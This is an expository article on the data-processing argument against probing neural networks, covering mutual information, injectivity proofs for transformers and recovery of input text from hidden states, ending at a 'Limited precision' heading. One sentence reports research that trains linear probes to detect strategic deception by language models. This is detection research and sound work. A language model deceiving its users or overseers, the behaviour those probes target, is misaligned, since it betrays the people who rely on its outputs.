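# The data-processing argument against probing neural networks for information

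## Probes, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Probing is a method for studying the inside of a neural network. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. When the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the numbers carry information about the property. The data-processing argument is an objection to that conclusion, based on a theorem of information theory. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used the theorem to argue that a layer holds exactly as much information about the property as the input text does.

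### Layers, representations and probes

Most of the debate concerns language models. A language model splits a text into words or pieces of words and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a list of typically several hundred or several thousand numbers, for every word or piece and passes these vectors to the next layer. The network's representation of an input at a given layer, written R, is the vector or vectors it computes for that input there. Because the layers combine each word's vector with those of its neighbours, the same word usually gets different vectors in different sentences.

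Probing needs that dependence on context for many of the properties it targets. Pimentel and colleagues use the word "love" as their example. It is a noun in "love is blind", but in other sentences it is a verb, and nobody can tell which from the word alone. Here the sentence is the input, written S, and the part of speech of "love" in that sentence is the property, written T. (Where a sentence has several words, S also includes a mark on the word in question.)

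Belinkov's (2021) survey *Probing Classifiers* describes an experiment of this kind in terms of two functions trained at different times. The first is the network f, which computes a representation f_l(x) of input x at layer l. The second is the probe g, which maps f_l(x) to the property. The researcher runs f, without changing it, over sentences that people have labelled with the correct parts of speech, and stores the resulting vectors. The researcher then trains g to predict the labels from the vectors and scores it on labelled sentences it wasn't trained on, often by accuracy, the share of labels it gets right. Doing this for every layer shows how the score changes through the network. Belinkov points out that each score depends on the choice of probe and labelled data as well as on the network.

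The simplest common probe is linear. For each part of speech, it multiplies every number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, then it predicts the part of speech with the highest total. Other probes are small neural networks. For their English part-of-speech experiment, Pimentel and colleagues had about 204,000 labelled words for training and 25,000 for testing, with 16 possible labels. They trained 50 probes of varying size and settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

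It is less clear what a high probing score shows than how to obtain one. Belinkov traces the method to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors that did not vary with context. Later groups applied it to translation systems, sentence vectors and image models because they wanted to understand systems whose internal numbers nobody could interpret directly. Some took a good score to mean that the representation captured the property with high quality, others that the information in it was readable or extractable. They took a poor score to mean that the property was absent or not in a usable form. A few also treated good scores as evidence of how the network performs its own task. Belinkov notes that researchers often use terms such as "quality" and "readability" without defining them precisely.

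Researchers have since used the same procedure to probe for properties far removed from grammar. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes to detect deception from a language model's internal vectors. One of their training sets paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

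### Entropy and mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues proposed an exact meaning for "information" in these conclusions. They observed that researchers informally describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about a property. Information theory already has a standard measure of how much information one variable carries about another, called mutual information, so they treated probing as an attempt to estimate it.

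The measure builds on entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced as a measure of uncertainty. If the property T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where the sum runs over all possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a single certain value has an entropy of 0. Sixteen equally common parts of speech would have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used, some labels are much more common than others, and they estimated the entropy at 3.61 bits.

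Conditional entropy, H(T|S), is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, for someone who has seen S. To compute it, take each possible sentence, work out the entropy of T given that sentence, and average the results, weighting each sentence by its probability. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S).

Suppose that "love" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time. Before seeing the sentence, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sentence always determines which it is, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If instead every sentence left the reader 90% sure of one answer, the remaining uncertainty would be about 0.47 bits and the mutual information about 0.53 bits.

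Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. On average, then, observing one variable never increases uncertainty about the other, though a single observation can. For example, if a word is a noun 90% of the time, an unusual sentence may make it equally likely to be a noun or not, which raises the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Other sentences must lower the uncertainty enough to offset this increase.

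Mutual information depends only on which inputs share a vector and on the probabilities involved, not on the values in the vectors. If every vector in a representation were replaced with an arbitrary new one, the mutual information with T would stay the same, provided that different vectors stayed different. Chodrow (2019), in the introductory notes *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, regards this independence from the form of description as a distinctive strength of information theory. It is awkward for probing, because a probe works with the actual numbers.

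### The data-processing inequality

A network computes its representation from the sentence alone. It has no separate access to the correct part of speech. The three variables therefore form a chain, T → S → R with R = f(S), in which any connection between T and R runs through S. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that, in such a chain,

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

No function of the sentence can have more mutual information with the property than the sentence itself has. Chodrow proves this by splitting one quantity in two ways. The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(T;S|R) = H(T|R) − H(T|S,R), which is the further reduction in uncertainty about T that learning S gives when R is already known.

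The quantity to split is the information that S and R together provide about T. Suppose someone learns R first and S second. Adding and subtracting H(T|R) gives

I(T;(S,R)) = H(T) − H(T|S,R)
= [H(T) − H(T|R)] + [H(T|R) − H(T|S,R)]
= I(T;R) + I(T;S|R).

This is the chain rule: the total is what the person learns from R plus what S then adds. The same rule in the opposite order gives

I(T;(S,R)) = I(T;S) + I(T;R|S).

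The last term is zero. Anyone who has the sentence can in principle run the network on it and obtain R, so being handed R as well resolves no further uncertainty. Setting the two expressions equal leaves

I(T;S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S|R).

Conditional mutual information is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of R, so it cannot be negative either, and the inequality follows. The equation is more useful than the inequality because its last term is the exact amount of information about T that f discards.

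The theorem does not require f to be deterministic. As Chodrow notes, it is enough that T and R are independent given S, so the theorem also applies to a network with random steps if the randomness is independent of T given S.

The data-processing inequality also applies between layers. Each layer of a language model computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the full set of vectors at a later layer cannot have more mutual information with T than the full set at an earlier one. The vector for a single word can gain mutual information with T, because a layer can bring in information from neighbouring words. For example, the vector for "love" may have more mutual information with the part of speech than the corresponding vector one layer down, but it cannot have more than the whole sentence has.

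### When the representation keeps everything

The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when I(T;S|R) = 0, which means that once R is known, S gives no further information about T. Statisticians call such an R a sufficient statistic of S for T. A function loses information only by giving the same output to different inputs, so R is sufficient exactly when all sentences with the same value of R give the same probability distribution over T.

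A toy language has only four sentences, all equally likely and each containing the word "love". The table shows three functions that turn a sentence into a representation, here a single number. One gives each sentence its own number, one encodes the part of speech of "love", and one counts the words.

| Sentence | "Love" is a | Numbering | Sorting | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love is blind | noun | 1 | 0 | 3 |
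| greed can blind love | noun | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| they love music | verb | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| we love films | verb | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **I(T;R), in bits** | | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| **I(T;S\|R), in bits** | | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The numbering function is injective, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output, so the representation keeps the full bit.

The sorting function is lossy, since nobody can tell from the output 0 which of the two noun sentences went in. It still keeps the full bit about the part of speech, because it merges only sentences in which the part of speech is the same.

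Counting words gives one noun sentence the same output as both verb sentences. An output of 4 always means a noun, but an output of 3, which occurs three times in four, leaves a one-in-three chance of a noun and 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits. The representation keeps 0.31 bits, and the two amounts add up to the original 1 bit, as the equation requires.

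So an injective function is sufficient for equality but not necessary. It preserves all the information about every property of the input that a researcher might probe for, whereas a lossy function may preserve one property and destroy another. Pimentel and colleagues also consider the grammatical role of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". In the four-sentence language, where "love" is otherwise the main verb, this role has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The numbering function keeps all 1.5 bits, but the sorting function keeps only 1 bit because it does not distinguish the subject from the object.

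### The ideal observer

Every probability in these definitions is a true probability, the actual frequency with which sentences and labels occur together. A guessing game that Chodrow describes illustrates what this assumes. A dealer draws a card, and before seeing it, a player states a probability for each suit. The player's penalty is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the suit drawn. Up to a change of scale, this is the only penalty that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome and that players expect to be lowest when they state the probabilities they believe.

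With four equally common suits, the best strategy needs 2 bits per card on average, which is the entropy of the suit. If the dealer announces the colour first, it needs only 1 bit, and the 1 bit saved is the mutual information between colour and suit. Both figures are for a player who knows the make-up of the deck. If someone secretly removes the black cards, a player who still gives each suit a probability of one quarter still needs 2 bits per card, while one who knows about the change needs only 1.

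A probe doesn't start with knowledge of how vectors and labels are jointly distributed. It has to learn their relation from a limited number of examples, so its loss gives only an estimate of the mutual information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) note the odd result that, if the distribution is already known, further examples drawn from it provide no Shannon information about the next one. They describe mutual information as an upper limit on what anyone could extract from one variable about another, which only someone who fully knows their joint distribution could reach.

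An observer who knows the distribution still has to do the calculation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would allow the interceptor to decrypt them, but in practice the interceptor may learn nothing. Xu and colleagues propose an alternative measure that depends on which prediction methods an observer may use. They show that it equals Shannon mutual information when the observer may use any method.

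Mutual information therefore measures what a predictor could extract if it knew the true distribution and had unlimited computing power. This ideal observer would get the same 1 bit about the part of speech from the output of either the numbering or the sorting function in the table. Anyone else would find the sorted output far easier to use, because getting a part of speech from a sentence's number requires a list of which sentence each number stands for, and for a real language that list would be infinite.

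## The argument that every layer holds the same information as the input

Alain and Bengio (2016) discussed the data-processing inequality in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, before Pimentel and colleagues applied it to probing. The inequality implies that a layer in the middle of an image classifier cannot hold more information about the label than the image does. Their example is a network that detects lions in pictures of the savannah. Whether a picture contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer can hold more of that bit than the picture does.

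Alain and Bengio's measurements seemed to conflict with this argument. They trained linear probes at successive layers of ResNet-50, a pretrained image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The probe was wrong 99% of the time on the image itself and 31% of the time after the last block of layers. Part of that drop comes from the probe having more inputs at later layers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer into a single number, which left the probe with 3 numbers for the image and 2,048 for the last block. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

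Alain and Bengio concede that this looks like a contradiction at first and explain why it isn't one. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so training pushes the earlier layers to arrange the data so that a linear function can predict the label. A linear probe measures how far this rearrangement has progressed, which can increase from layer to layer while the information stays the same or shrinks. To illustrate the difference, they compare a picture of a lion with a printout of hexadecimal digits. Only the picture would let someone recognize the danger in time, even though the printout contains more information.

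They therefore recommended linear probes as a measure of how easily a linear classifier can use a layer, and compared them to thermometers placed throughout the network. They also favoured linear probes because training one is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. But in the same paper they also described probing as a way to ask whether a part of the model has any information about some factor. Researchers who probed language models often described their work in similar terms, and Pimentel and colleagues took that description literally.

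### Four premises

Pimentel and colleagues did not number their premises, but their argument needs four:

1. Probing asks how much information a representation R has about a property T.
2. That amount is the mutual information I(T;R).
3. R is a deterministic function of the sentence S.
4. The function is injective.

If all four are true, the answer to the question in premise 1 is always I(T;S), the amount that the sentence itself has.

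Premise 1 is a claim about what researchers want to find out, and their writing supports it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of interpretability research, describes probing as evidence about whether a network's activations contain information about a property. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) applied probes to networks that make predictions from tables of data, to measure how much task-relevant information each layer contains. It concluded that later layers add features that lower layers lack. If "information" meant mutual information there, a later layer as a whole could not contain any that the layer below lacked.

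Premise 2 restates the informal question in terms of a quantity, mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues assert with little argument that this is the natural choice, though they point out that it gives probing a clean theoretical foundation.

Premise 3 is true of ordinary language models after training, because the same sentence always produces the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues represent this by assigning probability 1 to one vector and 0 to every other vector for a given sentence and position. Including R in the joint distribution of sentences and labels therefore adds no randomness.

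Assumption 1 in their paper is a strong form of Premise 4. It states that no two word positions, in the same sentence or different ones, ever get the same vector. They call this mild because of a counting argument. All possible sentences could be put in an infinite numbered list, but there are too many vectors of real numbers for any such list. Even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would have zero probability of coinciding. This shows that there are enough vectors to keep all sentences distinct, but a trained network doesn't pick its vectors at random. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for a common type of language model, whole texts get distinct vectors with probability one.

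### The proof

Theorem 1 in the paper by Pimentel and colleagues concerns BERT, a language model that computes a vector for every word from the whole sentence. BERT(S) stands for the full sequence of vectors. By premise 4 no two sentences share a sequence, so there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that takes each sequence of vectors back to its sentence. The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice:

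I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S))
≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

Going from the sentence to the vectors can't increase the mutual information with T, and neither can going from the vectors back to the sentence. Because the round trip ends at the original sentence, neither step can have lost any information about T, so I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S)). The proof assumes nothing about BERT except that it is injective, and T can be any property. The inverse could even be an impractical lookup table with an entry for every possible sentence.

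The result also holds for earlier layers. If two sentences had the same vectors at some middle layer, every later layer would receive the same input for both and compute the same output. So if the last layer gives different sentences different vectors, every earlier layer must too.

The strong form of premise 4 matters because probes usually read the vector of one word, not the whole sequence. If only whole sequences had to differ, "love" could have the same vector in two sentences, and that vector could lack the information that distinguishes the noun from the verb. Because Assumption 1 makes each word's vector unique, Pimentel and colleagues can infer that some function maps that vector back to its entire sentence. The vector then has the full mutual information too. This can't be true at the bottom of a network, before any layer has combined the words with their neighbours, so the equality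 for single vectors is a claim about higher layers only.

### Three conclusions

The theorem shows that the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues also claim that researchers know this before any experiment, and that the amount therefore reveals nothing about the network. Each of these conclusions needs its own support.

The equality does not determine how much information there is. How much a sentence reveals about the parts of speech of its words depends on the language and the labelling scheme, and has to be measured. In English, the probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on BERT reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, which suggests that the mutual information is at least about 3.38 bits. By the theorem, this estimate applies equally to the sentences and to BERT's representations of them. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore provide insight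 into language but none into the representations.

The claim that the equality can be known in advance rests on premises 3 and 4, which Pimentel and colleagues support by reasoning about networks in general rather than by testing one. If those premises are true, no experiment can find a layer that has lost information. A probe that does worse on a layer than another probe does on the input text must then be further from the ideal observer.

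The third conclusion requires more than equality in one network. The amount is uninformative because every injective function preserves it, including functions that have nothing to do with grammar. If only well-trained networks preserved the full amount, finding it in a network would be evidence that the network was well trained.

### Untrained networks and encrypted text

A network with random weights can be such a function. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers networks before the first step of training, so an untrained network's vectors have exactly as much mutual information with a property as the trained network's do. Alain and Bengio placed probes in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and saw the probes' test error fall from 8% to 2% as the data passed through its random layers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists the high accuracy of probes on random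 encoders among the reasons a good score doesn't by itself show that a network represents a property.

Training can also make a layer less useful to a probe without changing the mutual information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trained a network that is invertible whatever its weights. They used the top halves of handwritten digits and adjusted the weights to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognise. A linear classifier gets about 85% right from the raw pixels. It did significantly worse on the network's output, although every image still had its own vector. They add that a lossless compression format such as PNG would probably have a similar effect, since a linear classifier could do little with the compressed bits.

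Encryption is a more extreme case. A cipher with a fixed key never turns two texts into the same ciphertext, because the recipient couldn't tell which one the sender meant. The cipher is therefore injective, so the ciphertext has the same mutual information with any property as the original text. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) makes this point about the sentiment of a sentence. Xu and colleagues make it about RSA, a cipher whose encryption key can be public, so an observer with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message until one matched. The ideal observer wouldn't need the key, since it already knows how often each ciphertext occurs with each label.

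In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt imagines a box that responds to each logic problem only with a unique integer. The integer has as much mutual information with the solution as the problem does, but it makes the solution no easier to find. Hewitt's intuition is that such a box has no knowledge of the solutions.

Researchers studying how networks learn had already run into a similar difficulty. Two groups had measured the mutual information between a network's input and its layers, and plotted a long decline during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this quantity cannot decline in a deterministic network of the kind those groups used. For a finite set of inputs, it equals the entropy of the input for all weights except a set with probability zero. One of the experiments used 4,096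 equally likely inputs, so the true value was 12 bits throughout training.

The earlier groups had estimated the mutual information by sorting each neuron's output into bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins finer, the estimates converged on the constant value. They concluded that the coarse bins had instead detected the vectors for inputs of the same class moving closer together during training. Similarly, if a probe's score changes from layer to layer while the mutual information cannot, something other than mutual information must cause the change.

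### Two encoders with one bit each

The four-sentence language from the previous section, in which all sentences are equally likely, is small enough to show this completely. Encoders A and B each give the four sentences four different pairs of numbers.

| Sentence | "Love" is a | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| love is blind | noun | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| greed can blind love | noun | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
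| they love music | verb | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| we love films | verb | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Encoder B's first number gives the part of speech, with 0 for a noun and 1 for a verb, and its second number only keeps the sentences distinct. In encoder A, neither number alone gives the part of speech, because "love" is a noun when the two numbers match and a verb when they differ.

Both encoders are injective, so both keep the full bit about the part of speech. The chain rule shows how they distribute that bit. If R₁ and R₂ are the first and second numbers, then

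I(T;(R₁,R₂)) = I(T;R₁) + I(T;R₂|R₁).

With encoder A, each value of R₁ occurs with one noun and one verb, so R₁ alone gives 0 bits and R₂ supplies the whole bit once R₁ is known. With encoder B, R₁ gives the whole bit and R₂ adds nothing. Mutual information measures only the total, which is 1 bit for both encoders. An ideal observer could also turn A's pairs into B's by replacing the first number with 0 if the two numbers match and 1 if they differ, and leaving the second unchanged.

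A linear probe gets different results from the two encoders. It computes a score w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + b and predicts "noun" if the score is positive and "verb" if it is negative. With encoder B it can ignore the second number and label all four sentences correctly. With encoder A it would need a positive score for both nouns, which means

b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0,

and a negative score for both verbs, which means

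w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ + b < 0.

Adding the two conditions for nouns gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for verbs gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights satisfy both, so the best linear probe gets three of the four sentences right. A nonlinear probe that compares the two numbers gets all four right.

### What Pimentel and colleagues concluded

Pimentel and colleagues called their theorem, in a sense, a cynical statement. They wrote that, under their definition of probing, searching for syntax in a network's vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. But they did not recommend giving up probing. They acknowledged that earlier researchers might instead have wanted to know whether syntactic information is easier to extract from BERT's vectors than from the sequence of words, and they urged the field to define ease of extraction rigorously.

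They did not attempt a definition themselves, and they warned that the number of layers in a probe would not serve as one, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function on a bounded range of inputs if the layer is large enough. They also acknowledged that simple probes may reveal how a network structures its information and whether later computation can easily use it.

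The rest of their paper does not fit well with the theorem. They estimated how much more BERT's vectors reveal about a word than the word alone does, and reported the results as how much BERT encodes about syntax. By their own reasoning, exact values of these quantities would describe the language, not BERT.

A year later Pimentel and Cotterell called the equality a "rather unintuitive conclusion" and traced it to the assumption that the observer knows the true distribution. They criticised the earlier paper for considering only the case of unlimited data. They noted that an observer with unlimited data and computing power would have no reason to use a pretrained network's vectors.

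### Which premises can be denied

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks probe scores reveal something about a network has to reject one of the premises. Alain and Bengio's account of linear probes amounts to rejecting premise 1. If a probe measures how well a linear function separates the classes, it isn't meant to measure an amount of information, and the theorem doesn't affect it. But anyone who accepts this account has to explain why linear separability matters. This is easy for an image classifier, since its last layer has to separate the classes linearly. It is harder for part of speech, which a language model never has to output.

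Most later replies accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a learned representation can't have more Shannon information about a label than the input has, but can have more usable information. V-information defines usable information for an observer restricted to a fixed family of predictors, and Bayesian mutual information defines it for an agent with a stated prior and a finite set of examples. Hewitt argues that the purpose of probing is to measure the useful work a network has done on its input. Mutual information doesn't measure that work, since an ideal observer could do all of it itself, and Hewitt therefore considers mutual information the wrong basis for probing.

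Goldfeld and colleagues dropped premise 3. They added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, so that vectors close together became hard to tell apart. The mutual information between input and layer then depends on the weights and can change during training. In their tests on handwritten digits, a low level of noise left the number of errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while the highest level raised it to about 2,200. This result is less useful for probing because it describes the noisy network, and most researchers want to study networks that others have already trained without noise.

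Garg accepts the inequality and uses it to interpret probe scores. No probe can predict a property better than the best possible predictor given the full input, so that predictor's score is an upper limit with which the probe's score can be compared.

Premise 4 is the most open to direct testing. Pimentel and colleagues explicitly set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers, and rounding could give two sentences the same vectors. The proof would then fail, but the equality might still hold, because a lossy function can keep the full bit, as the sorting function did in the four-sentence language. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) points out that whether merging regions of a network's input space loses information about the true label depends on the data as well as the network.

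## Whether language models keep every input distinct

Premise 4, that no two inputs share a representation, is a factual claim about networks. Pimentel and colleagues supported it only by pointing out that there are far more vectors than sentences. But a network whose weights are all zero also has uncountably many vectors available, and it gives every sentence the same one.

The comparison with Gaussian vectors has a related gap. It assumes a fresh random draw for every sentence, whereas a network computes all its vectors with a single set of weights. Only the weights are random, and one draw of them could make many sentences share vectors, so a sound argument for the premise has to be about the weights.

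### A proof for decoder-only transformers

Nikolaou and colleagues gave such an argument for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama and most other current language models. These models split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector depends on the whole text. They proved that, with probability one, no two texts up to the model's maximum length have the same last-token vector at the final layer.

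Suppose a toy model has two weights and there are only two possible texts, the first represented by the number θ₁ and the second by the number θ₂. The texts collide only if θ₁ = θ₂. In the plane of all possible weights, the points where this happens form a line, which has no area, and the all-zero network is one point on that line. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of landing on it. In a real model, the weights that cause collisions form a more complicated set in a space with billions of dimensions, and the proof has to show that this set also has no volume, or "measure zero".

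The first step is to show that the last vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals a convergent power series near every point. A transformer is built from sums, products, exponentials, reciprocal square roots of positive numbers and an activation function, and combinations of real-analytic functions are real-analytic. This requires a smooth activation function, and all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, use a suitable one.

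The second step relies on a property of these functions. Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, the points where it is zero form a set of measure zero. For two texts s and s′ and weights θ, the function to consider is the squared distance between their last vectors,

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖².

The texts collide where h(θ) = 0. Nikolaou and colleagues show that h isn't zero everywhere by finding one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ in their last token or their length, the proof uses weights that reduce the last vector to a token vector plus a position vector. If the texts differ only in earlier tokens, it uses weights that make an attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, give the last position nearly all its input from the first place where the texts differ. The vocabulary is finite and texts have a maximum length,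 so there are only finitely many pairs of texts, and the set of weights where at least one pair collides still has measure zero. Standard initialisation draws the weights from a continuous distribution, so it avoids this set with probability one.

The third step of the proof extends the result to training. A step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is a step size between 0 and 1. This map is also real-analytic, and it is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it can't map a region of weight space with positive volume to a set with zero volume. After any fixed number of gradient steps, the weights therefore still have a continuous distribution, and the probability of a collision is still zero. The same reasoning applies to training on small batches, however the batches are chosen.

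Real training departs from these conditions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to earlier layers and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common in training large models. Von Strauss also points out that on a real computer the weights lie on a finite grid, where the measure-zero argument doesn't strictly apply. The theorem therefore suggests that collisions in a real model are unlikely, since nothing in ordinary training is designed to produce them, but it doesn't rule them out.

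The second step also depends on how the model encodes position. Llama and many other recent models have no position vectors. Position affects only the weights that attention uses when it averages over the tokens so far. If a text is one token repeated, attention averages identical vectors, and the result is the same however many there are. This happens at every layer, so "no" and "no no" would get the same last vector whatever the model's parameters. Llama avoids the problem by putting a special start token before every text, which gives attention a different vector to include in the average.

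The theorem doesn't cover BERT, the model that Pimentel and colleagues discussed, because the proof applies only to models that work from left to right. BERT is a bidirectional encoder, which computes each word's vector from the words on both sides. A similar proof may well be possible for BERT, because its components are smooth too. Without one, the premise that BERT keeps every input distinct still depends on the counting argument.

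### Searching for collisions

A statement about random weights doesn't show whether a particular trained model has collisions, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for them. They sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection called the Pile, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair of texts, about 5 billion pairs. No two vectors were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, the threshold they used for a collision. The table shows the smallest distances they found.

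| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances increase with depth, but the vectors also get longer, so the increase doesn't show that deeper layers separate texts better. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length, the separation was roughly constant across the layers of Llama and Qwen models.

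A random sample could miss the texts most likely to collide. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten texts whose vectors were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and compared the resulting vectors in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model and again finding no collisions.

In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage was about, but no two last vectors coincided. The smallest distance between any two at the final layer was 3.5 in Mistral-7B and 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The last vector evidently keeps differences that don't affect the next word.

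All these tests cover a tiny share of possible texts. For Gemma 3 1B, one-token texts alone form 34 billion pairs, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with text length.

### Recovering the text from the vectors

The proof by Pimentel and colleagues requires only that an inverse function exist. For decoder-only models, Nikolaou and colleagues found a practical algorithm for computing one, called SIPIT. It requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer.

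SIPIT recovers one token at a time. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps this token fixed and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. A text of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes at most about a million trials, whereas testing every possible text would take 50,257²⁰ trials. SIPIT usually needs far fewer than a million because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

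Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT with GPT-2 Small on 100 texts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of which were random strings. SIPIT recovered every token of every text, in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token when they rounded the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits.

Because SIPIT uses the vectors at all positions, each vector only has to distinguish the tokens that could come next, which takes less than 16 bits. Recovering the text this way is enough for the equality between the sentence and the full set of vectors, but it is much weaker evidence that the last vector alone contains the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues left recovery from the last vector to future work, and *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of the text that vector retains.

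Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used the vectors at all positions, but tried a different search on GPT-2. SIPIT checks an actual token at every step, while their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches before looking for the nearest tokens. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Most of the failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others.

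The search caused those failures, since SIPIT recovered all 100 texts in a direct comparison. The vectors also distinguished the right token from the wrong one, even where the search picked the wrong one. A correct token reproduced the target vector almost to the limit of the computer's precision, while the accumulated error of a wrong recovery was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of a text.

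Text can be recovered even after far more is discarded. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, discarded the vectors of gpt-oss-20b and kept only a record of which 4 of the 32 experts each of its 24 layers selected. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the record has at most 24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits per token. A decoder trained on 100 million tokens of text and their records identified 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler decoder that looked at each token's record separately identified 63.1%, so much of the success came from the surrounding tokens, which an ideal observer would also use.

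### The vector of a single word

Researchers probing for the part of speech of "love" often use the vector at "love" rather than the one at the end of the sentence. In a decoder-only model, the vector at "love" doesn't depend on later words. The sentences "love is blind" and "love your neighbour" start with the same token, so "love" has the same vector in both at every layer. If these were the only two sentences and were equally likely, the full sentence would provide 1 bit of information about whether "love" is a noun or a verb, and the vector at "love" would provide none.

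The strong form of premise 4, that every word in every sentence has its own vector, is therefore false for every decoder-only model. If P is the text up to and including the word, then

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;P) ≤ I(T;S).

If a network is injective, a token's vector has all the information in the text up to that token, but the whole sentence can have more. The last token's vector has all the information in the sentence, as does the full set of vectors in a layer. BERT isn't limited to the preceding text, since its vectors depend on the words on both sides. The theorem therefore covers models in which a single word's vector can have less information than the sentence, but it doesn't cover BERT, the model Pimentel and colleagues argued from.

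Researchers also probe parts or summaries of a vector, which can lose information that the full vector keeps. In the earlier example with two encoders, the first number from encoder A gave 0 bits about the part of speech, although both numbers together gave the full bit. A single neuron with a 16-bit output has at most 65,536 possible values, too few to give each of 100,000 texts a different one. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a sentence can also give different sentences the same result. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average if the bottom layer has only word vectors, without position. The data-processing argument doesn't determine how much information such partial representations have, and one neuron can have more than another, so measuring the amount can reveal something about the network.

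### Limited precision

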